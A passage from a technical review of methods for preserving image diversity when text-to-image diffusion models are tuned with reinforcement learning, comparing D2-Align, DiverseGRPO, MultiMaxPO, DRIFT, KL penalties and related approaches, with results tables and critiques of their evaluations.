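In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) correct one reward model instead of adding others. Their method, D2-Align (CVPR 2026), starts from the observation that HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy images and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. D2-Align replaces hand-picked words with a learned vector.

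HPS-v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into vectors and measures the cosine similarity between them. D2-Align shifts the prompt vector $e$ by a vector $b$, which is the same for every prompt:

$$e_{\pm} = \frac{e \pm b}{\|e \pm b\|}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

The corrected reward is the similarity between the image and $\tilde e$, with $\omega = 1.5$. The first stage freezes the generator and trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected reward of the generator's images. The second stage freezes $b$ and tunes the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

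Chen and colleagues explain $b$ as removing the reward model's bias. The formulas suggest another explanation. If $b$ is small and roughly perpendicular to $e$, then $\tilde e \approx e + 2b$, so the corrected reward is approximately the original score plus a bonus for images that point in the direction of $b$. The first stage chooses $b$ to suit the base model's images, so the bonus should favour images that look typical of that model. This would discourage drift towards gloss in much the same way as a KL penalty. Under either explanation, the corrected reward is still fixed, so its optimum is still a single image.

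To measure the results, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, which has 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- **Identity:** the average similarity between generated faces, for prompts that ask for different ages, ethnicities and features. Lower is better.
- **Style:** how much of a large collection of paintings the generated images resemble, for prompts that name different art styles.
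- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast, for prompts that ask for different tones.

Only the layout score compares images for the same prompt, so only it measures diversity collapse directly. The other scores mainly test whether the model still responds to different instructions. But the layout score is flawed, because it also rises when a model draws the wrong number of objects in some images.

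The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev. SRPO is the method from Shen and colleagues that the previous section described.

| Method | Training reward | HPS-v2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
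| SRPO | HPS | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | HPS | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS + CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D2-Align | HPS + CLIP | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

These figures include some of the few measurements of how a combined reward affects variety. Adding CLIP to HPS improved all four of Flow-GRPO's diversity scores, although style, layout and tone stayed below the base model's. The HPS score also fell from 0.367 to 0.343, so part of the diversity gain may have come from moving less far along the same reward-diversity curve.

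The fairest comparison for D2-Align is that Flow-GRPO run, because both reached 0.343 on HPS-v2.1. D2-Align did better on all four kinds of variety, including layout, where it scored 0.636 against 0.506. It also raised ImageReward and PickScore, which it didn't train on. However, D2-Align trained its generator for 20 steps and Flow-GRPO for 300, and the two methods update the generator differently. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, but its HPS score ended below the base model's.

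Chen and colleagues also asked 20 people which of five models gave the most varied images that still followed the prompts. D2-Align came first in all four categories. On tone, for example, it got 34% of the votes, compared with 27% for the base model and 8% for Flow-GRPO.

They also used the learned vector to correct the reward in DanceGRPO, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The layout score rose from 0.488 to 0.604 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the base model's. But HPS-v2.1 was only 0.319, compared with 0.361 without the correction, so most of the reward gain was lost. Comparing the corrected model with an earlier checkpoint of the uncorrected run that has the same HPS score would show how much of the variety came from the correction.

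## Rewarding variety directly

Combining or correcting reward models changes which image scores highest, but the program still scores each image on its own. Copies of a good image therefore score as high as different images of the same quality. To favour variety, the program has to score images together.

### Scoring images as a set

The average of a single-image reward is $\sum_i p_i r_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of images of kind $i$. This is linear in the shares, so moving probability to the best kind always helps. Now suppose the program draws two images for the same prompt and adds a bonus $\lambda$ if they are of different kinds. The objective becomes

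$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

The second term is largest when all kinds are equally common. In the cat example with $\lambda = 0.25$, the best mixture is 13% photographs, 33% drawings and 53% paintings. It has a mean reward of 0.94 and 2.64 effective kinds, very close to the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$.

Unlike the penalty, the bonus does not depend on the base model, so it can raise variety above the base model's but does nothing to keep the images realistic. A weak bonus also lets some kinds of image disappear. Photographs disappear at $\lambda = 0.15$ and drawings at $\lambda = 0.05$, while a KL-penalized optimum always keeps at least a trace of both.

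Clark and colleagues tried a bonus of this type in the DRaFT experiments, after dropout had failed to prevent the collapse. They added it to the aesthetic reward and based it on how much the images in a training batch differed. To save computation, they compared each image with the one at the same position in the reversed batch instead of comparing every pair. Neither Euclidean distance nor LPIPS gave satisfactory results as the measure of difference. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylized pictures.

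The set-up may have contributed to this failure. Small DRaFT runs used batches of four images, and with 45 animal prompts, most pairs probably showed different animals. The term would then mainly have rewarded differences between prompts, whereas diversity collapse is a loss of variety within one prompt. LPIPS also responds mostly to colour and texture, which a model can exaggerate without changing the poses.

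### Matching a reference set

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for resembling a varied set of real images. The program generates a small set, usually five images, and compares their features with those of about 50 reference images. One version of the reward is the negative of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between two distributions that needs only samples from each. Up to a constant, it is

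$$2\,\mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\,K(x_i, y_j) \;-\; \mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\,K(x_i, x_j)$$

where $K$ measures similarity, the $x_i$ are generated images and the $y_j$ are references. The first term alone would be highest for five copies of the most typical reference image. The second term penalizes the copies.

One score for a set of five images doesn't indicate which of them to reinforce. Miao and colleagues therefore give each image the set's score minus the score of the set without that image. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the image, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't bias the update.

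Miao and colleagues tested the method on a model that generates images of ImageNet classes, using strong classifier guidance, which makes images more typical of their class but less varied. At a guidance strength of 3, tuning with MMD raised recall against real photographs from 40.4% to 49.3%, while precision, a measure of realism, fell from 82.1% to 81.3%. (The published recall and precision for MMD at strength 4 are identical to those from a separate experiment on selecting images, so they may be a copying error.) They also tried recall itself as the reward, but this raised recall only to 45.2%, probably because recall is too coarse a signal when a set has only five images.

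One experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used the prompt "a headshot of a person" and 50 reference faces, half with glasses. The reported divergence from an even split fell from 0.375 (roughly 90 to 10) to 0.0006 (within two percentage points of even).

These runs used no quality reward, so they show that reinforcement learning can add variety, but not that a model can keep that variety while PickScore rises. The method also needs suitable reference images for each prompt or class. Results got worse with 5 references instead of 30 or more.

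### DiverseGRPO's bonus for rare clusters

DiverseGRPO needs no reference images, because it looks for different kinds of picture within each GRPO group. The program first measures the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every two images generated for a prompt and converts it to a similarity, $e^{-d_{ij}^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ is a scale setting. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the images as a network with stronger links between similar ones and divides the network where the links are weak. Each image in a cluster of $n_k$ images, out of $N$ in the group, gets the bonus

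$$E_i = \sqrt{N/n_k}$$

If 24 images form clusters of 18, 5 and 1, the bonuses are 1.15, 2.19 and 4.90. The program adds $b$ times the bonus to the quality score, with $b = 0.7$ in the main experiments, and computes the group-relative advantage from the sum.

The bonus changes the final shares of the modes. Under the replicator equation, which Liu and colleagues use to explain the collapse, a mode with share $w_k$ now has an effective reward of $\bar r_k + b/\sqrt{w_k}$. The shares stop changing when this sum is equal for all modes. For the cat rewards and $b = 0.1$, that happens at about 10% photographs, 21% drawings and 69% paintings. In theory no mode can vanish, because its bonus grows without limit as it becomes rarer, but in practice a group of 24 limits the bonus to 4.90, and a kind of picture that never appears in a group gets no bonus.

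If the program always forms the same number of clusters, it will split up even near-identical images, and the bonus will reward trivial differences. The scales of the two scores are also puzzling. PickScore averages about 0.88 in the published results, but the bonuses in the example differ by 2.6 after being multiplied by 0.7, which would outweigh any plausible difference in quality. The program presumably rescales one of the scores first.

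### Its penalty on early steps

The second part of DiverseGRPO is based on a measurement of when images diverge. Liu and colleagues generated images that shared the first part of the denoising process and then separated. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in these early steps because it is divided by the variance of the added noise, which is largest then.

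They replace it with half the squared difference between the two models' step means, without the division. They call this a Wasserstein penalty, after another distance between distributions, and apply it only to the first four steps; training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses ten.

Removing the division balances the penalty better between early and late steps, but doesn't by itself strengthen it on the early ones. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and ten equal steps, the KL penalty multiplies the squared difference by about 1.1 at the step starting from $t=0.9$ and by about 41 at the step starting from $t=0.2$. The new multipliers are 0.5 and 0. A developer can now raise the overall weight to protect the early steps without restricting the late ones.

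The table compares DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO. FID measures the distance from the base model's images.

| Generator and training reward | Method | DreamSim diversity | FID | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.128 | 56.2 | 0.881 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.152 | 43.1 | 0.884 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.138 | 68.7 | 0.875 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.158 | 62.5 | 0.878 |
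| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 0.163 | 34.0 | 0.845 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.185 | 29.8 | 0.846 |

DiverseGRPO's diversity was 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO's, at slightly higher quality. FID improved too, although unlike DreamSim it isn't part of the bonus. The table omits the base models, so it doesn't show how much variety both methods lost. Flow-GRPO ran without its KL penalty in this comparison because the penalty slowed the gains in quality, so some of DiverseGRPO's advantage may come from having any penalty.

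In an ablation, the early-step penalty alone improved the trade-off between quality and diversity, and adding the bonus improved it further. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model happened to draw a rare side view of an elephant at training step 720. The bonus reinforced that view, and the model kept producing it.

### Covering a list of attributes

A developer who knows which kinds of variety matter can name them in advance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of images for jointly covering a list of attributes, such as colours. A fixed scorer rates every image $x_i$ on every attribute $d$, giving $r_d(x_i)$ between 0 and 1. The score of a set of $k$ images takes the best image for each attribute and adds up the results:

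$$G_k = \sum_d \max_{i \le k} r_d(x_i)$$

Suppose the attributes are red, green and blue, and each car scores 1 on its own colour and 0 on the others. One car of each colour gives a total of 3, while three red cars give 1. The order of operations matters because if the program first added up each car's scores, every car would get 1 and the two sets would tie.

When each image has exactly one attribute and attribute $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected score is

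$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_d \big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

Each term is the probability that the attribute appears at least once. Raising $q_d$ increases the score at a rate of $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$, which is larger for rarer attributes. In the cat example with $k=3$, the rate is 1.92 for paintings and 0.75 for photographs. Onoda and colleagues prove that for $k>1$, only an even split maximizes the score. For $k=1$, every mixture gets the same score, so the program must score images in sets.

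Their algorithm, MultiMaxPO, again credits each image with what the set would lose without it. For one attribute, that is the image's lead over the runner-up, or zero if another image scores at least as well. The algorithm averages this credit over many small sets drawn from a larger group, subtracts a baseline, standardizes the result for each attribute and sums the results across attributes. It then makes a Flow-GRPO update with a KL penalty.

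Onoda and colleagues first tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover seven colour categories computed directly from the pixels. In batches of 12 images, the average best score per colour rose from 0.236 to 0.370, compared with 0.227 when GRPO scored each image separately.

Next they tuned the model to vary the perceived race of people in its images, using five categories and a CLIP-based scorer, and tested it on 200 occupations not used in training. The fairness score in the table is 1 when the categories are equally common across all the images and 0 when all the images fall into the same category. FairFace is a separate classifier that was not used in training.

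| Method | Fairness, CLIP | Fairness, FairFace | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.784 |
| GRPO, images scored separately | 0.450 | 0.521 | 0.769 |
| GRPO, credit from category counts | 0.479 | 0.561 | 0.784 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

The improvement on FairFace suggests that the model didn't just exploit the CLIP scorer. But variety within a single prompt improved much less than these scores imply. All five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-image batches, against 9% for the base model and 86% for a generator that picks each category with equal probability. The pooled shares can look balanced even if the model shows mostly one group for one occupation and another group for the next.

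Fairness rose sharply as $k$ increased to 5, the number of categories. Beyond that, only the CLIP score used in training kept rising, which is an early sign of overoptimization.

The method can't reinforce an attribute that never appears in the model's samples, and it doesn't increase diversity without a list of attributes. Only the colour experiment, which multiplied each colour score by PickScore, included a quality reward. The runs therefore provide little evidence on whether the method would maintain coverage while strongly optimizing a quality reward.

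### DRIFT

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues propose DRIFT, which makes three changes to GRPO. The first is to train on a subset of each group. The program generates twice as many images as it needs, finds the one with the closest neighbours by DreamSim distance, and keeps that image and those neighbours. Liu and colleagues call this reward-concentrated sampling, although the selection ignores the rewards. They report that similar-looking images tend to have similar rewards, so the selection removes outliers that would otherwise sharpen the distribution.

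Surprisingly, training on the most similar images preserved variety, possibly because the program makes no direct update on the unusual images it discards and so doesn't make them less likely when they score badly. With 16 candidates per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on a selected eight gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.582 and a normalized reward of 0.730, while training on all 16 gave 0.468 and 0.536. The result is fairly convincing, since slower learning can't explain a gain in both diversity and reward. The selection made training about 28% slower than generating only eight images.

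The second change adds random noise to the prompt embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator. This added noise is strongest at the start of denoising and fades to zero by the time the diffusion noise level reaches 0.4. Adding it during training improved the reward-diversity trade-off even when none was added at test time. Adding it only at test time made no noticeable difference.

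The third change is a bonus for each image's average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, clipped to between 0 and 1. The program standardizes the reward and the bonus separately and adds the resulting advantages:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,A_i^{\text{diversity}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Liu and colleagues separate the two because the spread of rewards changes during training and differs between reward models, which would make a fixed weight on the raw scores hard to choose.

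The ablation table gives the percentage gains in diversity at a similar reward, and in reward at a similar diversity, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore.

| Components | DreamSim | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | 8.5 | 5.4 | 11.1 |
| Subset | 24.2 | 7.3 | 45.8 |
| Bonus | 49.8 | 49.3 | 55.0 |
| Prompt noise and subset | 30.4 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Prompt noise and bonus | 59.9 | 26.5 | 81.2 |
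| Subset and bonus | 65.2 | 49.0 | 79.8 |
| All three | 83.5 | 49.6 | 127.0 |

The bonus contributes most, accounting for essentially the whole gain in recall, which is the measure here furthest from what DRIFT trains on. Combining the bonus with prompt noise gives a smaller gain in recall than using the bonus alone. The DreamSim results are biased towards DRIFT because both the subset selection and the bonus use DreamSim. The reward percentages depend on where zero falls on the normalized PickScore scale, so 127% doesn't mean the images are more than twice as good.

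A very large $\lambda$ held back the reward, and a very small one preserved too little variety. Too low a clipping limit put most images at the limit early in training, which weakened the bonus and let diversity fall quickly. (The next section compares DRIFT with other methods.)

### Does the bonus leave the optimum unchanged?

Liu and colleagues present a theorem that the diversity bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. It relies on potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The idea is to assign each state a number, its potential, and to reward each step for the change in potential. DRIFT's potential is the diversity $d(x_t)$, so the bonus for one denoising step is $\gamma d(x_{t-1}) - d(x_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Added up over all $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms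 cancel:

$$\gamma^T d(x_0) - d(x_T) = \gamma^T d(x_0)$$

The last equality holds because Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero. The total bonus therefore rewards the diversity of the finished image, which depends on the policy.

This leftover term is a known problem in tasks that end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) derives the same term for any process with finitely many steps, and notes that maximizing the shaped reward then differs from maximizing the original. Müller and Kudenko (2025), whose *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* Liu and colleagues cite for their scheme, state that the potential must be zero in every final state.

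The proof in DRIFT's appendix doesn't impose this condition. It subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$ and shows that the result satisfies the equation for optimal values in the shaped problem. At the last denoising step, this gives the finished image a future value of $-\lambda d(x_0)$, but that value must be zero because no steps follow. The correct value of the last step is therefore higher than the proof's value by $\lambda\gamma d(x_0)$, which differs between images and can change which one is best.

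The theorem also treats $d$ as a fixed property of a state, but an image's diversity depends on the other images in the group, which the policy itself generates.

Adding a diversity bonus to the reward changes the optimal mix of images. Suppose images of kind A have a reward of 1 and images of kind B have 0.9, and the distance is 1 between kinds and 0 within a kind. Without a bonus, the best model produces only A. If the program adds half of each image's average distance from the others to its reward, both kinds have the same total reward when 60% of the images are A, so training settles at that share.

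Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for exploration bonuses. In DRIFT, the total bonus would then be zero for every image, and because GRPO uses only the total, the bonus would have no effect. In an algorithm that rewards individual steps, a correct potential could still help during learning, but the optimum would be the same collapsed model as without the bonus. DRIFT's bonus can preserve variety in the long run only because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

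Standardizing the two advantages separately changes the example again. In a group with five A's and three B's, the reward advantages are 0.77 for A and -1.29 for B, and the diversity advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A has the higher total advantage no matter how common it becomes, so the model still ends up producing only A, but more slowly. With $\lambda$ above 1, the model would settle at an even split regardless of the difference in reward. Real images also vary within each kind, so the switch between these outcomes should be less abrupt, but DRIFT's chosen weights may delay the collapse more than they prevent it.

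### How broken images earn the bonus

Noisy images inflate distance-based measures of variety, so they receive a large diversity bonus. Liu and colleagues clip DRIFT's bonus for this reason, but they clip it before standardizing it, and standardization can undo the clipping. Suppose seven images in a group of eight have an average distance of about 0.5 from the others, and the eighth, which is broken, has 1.2. Clipping reduces 1.2 to 1.0, but the broken image is still the only outlier, so its diversity advantage is 2.65 with or without clipping.

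The reward model is then the main protection. If it scores the broken image equally far below the rest, the reward advantage is -2.65 and the total at $\lambda = 0.5$ is about -1.3, so training makes such images less likely. If it gives the broken image an average score, the total is about +1.3 and training reinforces the image. HPS, for example, was barely better than chance at distinguishing clean images from ones with structural errors. DiverseGRPO has the same weakness, since a broken image is likely to form its own cluster.

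A reference set only partly stops a variety reward from favouring broken images. With the MMD reward, training scores each image by its average similarity to the references minus its average similarity to the generated images. Suppose the references contain two kinds of image in equal numbers, similarity is 0.9 within a kind and 0.1 between kinds, and the model produces only the first kind. Another image of the first kind then scores -0.4, an image of the missing kind scores +0.4, and a broken image that resembles nothing scores 0. Training therefore favours the missing kind most, but it still favours a broken image over another image of the first kind.

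Another safeguard is to multiply variety by quality instead of adding them. Onoda and colleagues do this in their colour experiment. However, the average PickScores in their race experiments range only from about 0.73 to 0.81, and multiplying by such similar numbers would barely penalize a bad image unless the program rescales them. GARDO's rule is stricter, because a broken image gains from being unusual only if it scores above the group average.

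## How much variety each method keeps and what it costs in reward

Percentages from different papers can't be compared directly, but two studies each tested several methods. Jena and colleagues tested KL penalties, LoRA scaling and annealed importance guidance (AIG), which shifts gradually from the base model to the tuned one during denoising. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compared their method, DRIFT, with several reinforcement learning methods and ∇-GFlowNet. Only the KL penalty appears in both studies, so neither shows whether AIG is better or worse than DRIFT.

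### KL penalties, LoRA scaling and annealed importance guidance

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with one-step DRaFT, using PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. For each of the four pairings of model and reward, they traced one curve from eight KL weights, one from a range of LoRA scales and one from seven AIG schedules. They measured reward on about 4,800 prompts and diversity on 40 complex prompts with 50 images each.

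AIG had the best trade-off between reward and diversity for both models tuned on PickScore, on every diversity measure. LoRA scaling came close on FID, but its recall was low and its spectral covariance distance was high, especially on SDXL. FID can improve because the average image moves back towards the base model's, even if whole kinds of image are still missing and recall stays low. Scaling down the LoRA therefore probably restored the base model's typical look more than the variety of its images.

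With HPSv2 as the reward, AIG's lead was smaller, and the KL penalty did better than LoRA scaling, although LoRA scaling had generally done better on PickScore. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, because every KL weight needs its own training run, while all the LoRA scales and AIG schedules reuse a single trained model.

The set-up also favoured AIG in two ways. First, the KL penalty corrected the model directly only at the last denoising step. Second, every model used the same random seeds as the base model. AIG tends to keep the base model's layout for each seed, and recall measures how well the tuned images cover those same base images, so a model with equally varied layouts assigned to different seeds would probably score lower. Generating the base images from fresh seeds would show how much this matters.

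The unregularized DRaFT models had lower CLIP scores than the base models, so prompt-matching, as measured by CLIP, did not trade off against diversity. At a given level of diversity, AIG had higher CLIP scores than LoRA scaling on most sets of prompts. The exception was prompts for photographs, where AIG kept more of the cartoon-like style that reward tuning had introduced.

In the user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing nine images from AIG with nine from unregularized DRaFT for the same prompt. They judged which set was more diverse, which looked better and which matched the prompt better. AIG won clearly on diversity and quality without losing on prompt-matching. The result held for all four pairings, and also when Jena and colleagues gave every participant equal weight. But unregularized DRaFT is the easiest baseline to beat, and the study doesn't show whether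 people would prefer AIG to a scaled LoRA or a KL-penalized model with the same reward.

### DRIFT's comparison

The November 2026 version of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* has the broadest comparison of training-time methods. Liu and colleagues generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The table gives their results for models tuned on PickScore, with the reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Lost" is the share of the base model's DreamSim diversity that tuning removed.

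| Method | SD 1.5 diversity | Lost | Reward | SD 3.5 Medium diversity | Lost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.748 | – | 0.265 | 0.647 | – | 0.173 |
| DDPO | 0.397 | 47% | 0.585 | – | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 49% | 0.593 | 0.376 | 42% | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 44% | 0.550 | 0.401 | 38% | 0.741 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 0.419 | 44% | 0.557 | 0.397 | 39% | 0.711 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 39% | 0.618 | 0.444 | 31% | 0.854 |
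| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 40% | 0.653 | 0.440 | 32% | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 24% | 0.919 | 0.469 | 27% | 0.913 |

DRIFT has both the highest reward and the highest diversity of the tuned models, so slow learning can't explain its lead in diversity. That lead is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium DRIFT kept only about 6% more diversity than GARDO. Every method lost about a quarter or more of the base model's diversity.

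DRIFT's diversity gains of 4% to 81% are averages over the rows of such tables. The abstract describes them as gains "at matched alignment", but the rewards in those rows are far from matched. The mismatch probably doesn't exaggerate DRIFT's gains, since DRIFT has the higher reward. The baselines' low rewards are still a concern, because better settings might have given them more reward for the same loss of diversity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain GRPO lost half its diversity while gaining only about half as much reward as DRIFT.

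DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so the other measures matter more. The next table shows what share of the base model's score each method lost on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on each of four measures. CLIP distance is the average squared distance between the CLIP features of images for the same prompt.

| Method | DreamSim | CLIP distance | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49% | 59% | 53% | 80% |
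| GRPO with KL penalty | 44% | 59% | 45% | 71% |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 44% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| DiverseGRPO | 40% | 54% | 48% | 73% |
| DRIFT | 24% | 47% | 43% | 70% |

Measured by CLIP distance, DRIFT lost nearly half of the variety, twice the share it lost when measured by DreamSim. It still did best, though it nearly tied on the Vendi score and recall with ∇-GFlowNet, which had a much lower reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (48.7 versus 45.9), and GRPO with a KL penalty had slightly higher recall than DRIFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

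The last two columns are easy to misread. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of images, and the base model scored 79 with only 40 images per prompt, so the calculation must have pooled images from different prompts. A model that drew the same image every time for a given prompt could therefore still score close to 40, because there were 40 prompts. The base model's recall is exactly 1 because its batch of images was compared with itself. A second batch from the same model would score lower, so the 70% to 80% drops in recall overstate the effect of tuning.

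Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Several baselines had much higher rewards than in the smaller test. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, ∇-GFlowNet's reward rose from 0.557 to 0.891, while DRIFT's rose only from 0.919 to 0.939. The new prompts alone are unlikely to explain this, since the base model's reward barely changed, but different checkpoints or a different rescaling might.

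In the larger test, DRIFT and ∇-GFlowNet reached nearly the same reward, but DRIFT lost 17% of the base model's DreamSim diversity while ∇-GFlowNet lost 39%. DRIFT's CLIP distance was also 44% higher, so its advantage isn't limited to the measure it trains on. But recall (0.339 against 0.335) and the Vendi score (56.5 against 55.9) were again almost the same, and DRIFT's FID from the base model was higher (22.1 against 19.0). DRIFT's images for a prompt are further apart, but there is little sign that they cover more of what the base model could draw.

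### How the older methods held up

The same experiments are a useful retest of the baselines because the team running them had no stake in making those methods look good. McAllister and colleagues had written that nobody knew how GFlowNets compared with Flow-GRPO. These larger experiments partly answer that question for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On PickScore, ∇-GFlowNet and GRPO reached similar rewards (0.790 and 0.803), but ∇-GFlowNet lost 31% of its diversity and GRPO lost 44%. On HPSv2, ∇-GFlowNet ended slightly less diverse than GRPO but with a much higher reward (0.864 against 0.737), so that result doesn't show which method has the better trade-off between reward and diversity.

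In the retest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model tuned with ∇-GFlowNet on HPSv2 kept 61% of its diversity in the 40-prompt test, close to the 65% reported in the original paper. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the aesthetic-score runs.

The 40-prompt test also mostly confirmed DiverseGRPO's reported results. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DiverseGRPO raises the Vendi score by 13% to 18% with no loss of quality. In the test, its Vendi score was 12% to 19% higher than plain GRPO's in three of the four settings and 7% lower in the fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on HPSv2.

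GARDO kept less variety in the retest than in its original paper, where He and colleagues tuned on GenEval and measured more variety than in the base model. In the retest, tuning on PickScore reduced variety by 31% to 39%. The two tests also measured diversity differently, and the original paper's measure favoured GARDO.

### What a fair comparison would fix

A fair comparison of diversity would match methods on reward rather than training time. McAllister and colleagues' method reached one level of a combined reward in a nineteenth of the GPU time Flow-GRPO needed. It would therefore have looked much worse at preserving variety at equal training time, even though the two methods lost about the same amount of diversity for a given reward. Liu and colleagues matched checkpoints cautiously in their frontier plots for DRIFT. Because checkpoints rarely line up exactly, they chose DRIFT checkpoints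 that slightly exceeded the baseline's reward or diversity.

Average reward can also stay high when a few images in a varied batch are bad. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) instead plots diversity against the reward of the worst image in the batch. This would help catch broken images that receive a diversity bonus.

Each method also needs settings that suit it. In He and colleagues' test on a toy generator that produces clusters of points, DDPO could not raise the reward with a large KL weight and collapsed with a small one. Testing a single weight therefore shows little about what a KL penalty can do. DRIFT's comparison used only a weight of 0.001, a tenth of what Flow-GRPO used for PickScore, so it may understate how well the penalty works. Kang and colleagues did vary the weight when they compared SQDF with KL-penalized DRaFT and DDPO,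 but they tried only three values for each method. For DRaFT, these ran from 0.03 to 0.04, while Jena and colleagues searched a 500-fold range.

Searching for a KL weight also uses compute that LoRA scaling and AIG don't need. If every method had the same compute budget, the compute saved with those two could go toward something else, such as a second training seed.

Comparisons between methods also depend on whether they get equal numbers of reward queries or equal training time. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave SQDF and SEIKO the same 15,360 reward queries, but SQDF made 20 rounds of updates between batches of queries and SEIKO made five. That is fair if the reward comes from paid human raters, but less so if GPU time is the main expense. In another experiment, they limited DDPO to 500 training steps instead of 2,000 because 500 steps took as long as SQDF's full run.

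Comparisons should use diversity measures that no method trained on. Human judgments would also help if the images came from models with matched rewards. Classifier-free guidance must be the same throughout, since it reduces variety even without tuning. McAllister and colleagues found that the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes varied but poor images without guidance, and that adding guidance makes them much better but less varied. The share of diversity lost therefore depends on whether the base model is sampled with or without guidance.

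Finally, a fair test would repeat the training with different seeds. The DRIFT paper lists one training seed for every setting, so its error bars presumably show variation among the generated images, not between training runs. Neither study meets all of these conditions, and the team's own method came out ahead in both.

### Costs and main failures

In the table below, extra cost is relative to the same training without the protection. "Adjustable" means that a developer can change the method's strength without another training run. (Users can scale any LoRA afterwards, whichever method trained it.)

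| Method | Extra training cost | Needs reward gradient | Adjustable after training | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Base model runs at every step; one run per weight | No | No | Allows collapse if weak, blocks reward if strong |
| DDRL | Diffusion loss on data samples | No | No | Depends on suitable data |
| MARA | Base-model probabilities | No | No | Diffusion models don't provide these directly |
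| Pref-GRPO | Many pairwise judgments | No | No | Limits reward hacking, but no evidence on variety |
| GRPO-Guard, Flow-DPPO | Very little | No | No | Small updates still add up |
| GARDO | Two small reward models, image encoder | No | No | Moving reference weakens the penalty |
| Finite difference flow optimization | None | No | No | Loses variety as fast as Flow-GRPO at equal reward |
| ELEGANT | Reward predictor, second diffusion process | Yes | No | Users must run both processes |
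| Adjoint Matching | Backward pass through the base model | Yes | No | Target is narrow at small β |
| VGG-Flow | Second network | Yes | No | Protects small-scale variety less |
| SQDF | Consistency model, replay buffer | Yes | No | Poor reward estimates at noisy steps |
| DAG | Flow network | No | No | Target leaves out the base model |
| ∇-GFlowNet | Second network | Yes | No | Target is narrow at the usual exponents |
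| Relative trajectory balance | Memory for whole denoising paths | No | No | Low loss can hide missing kinds of image |
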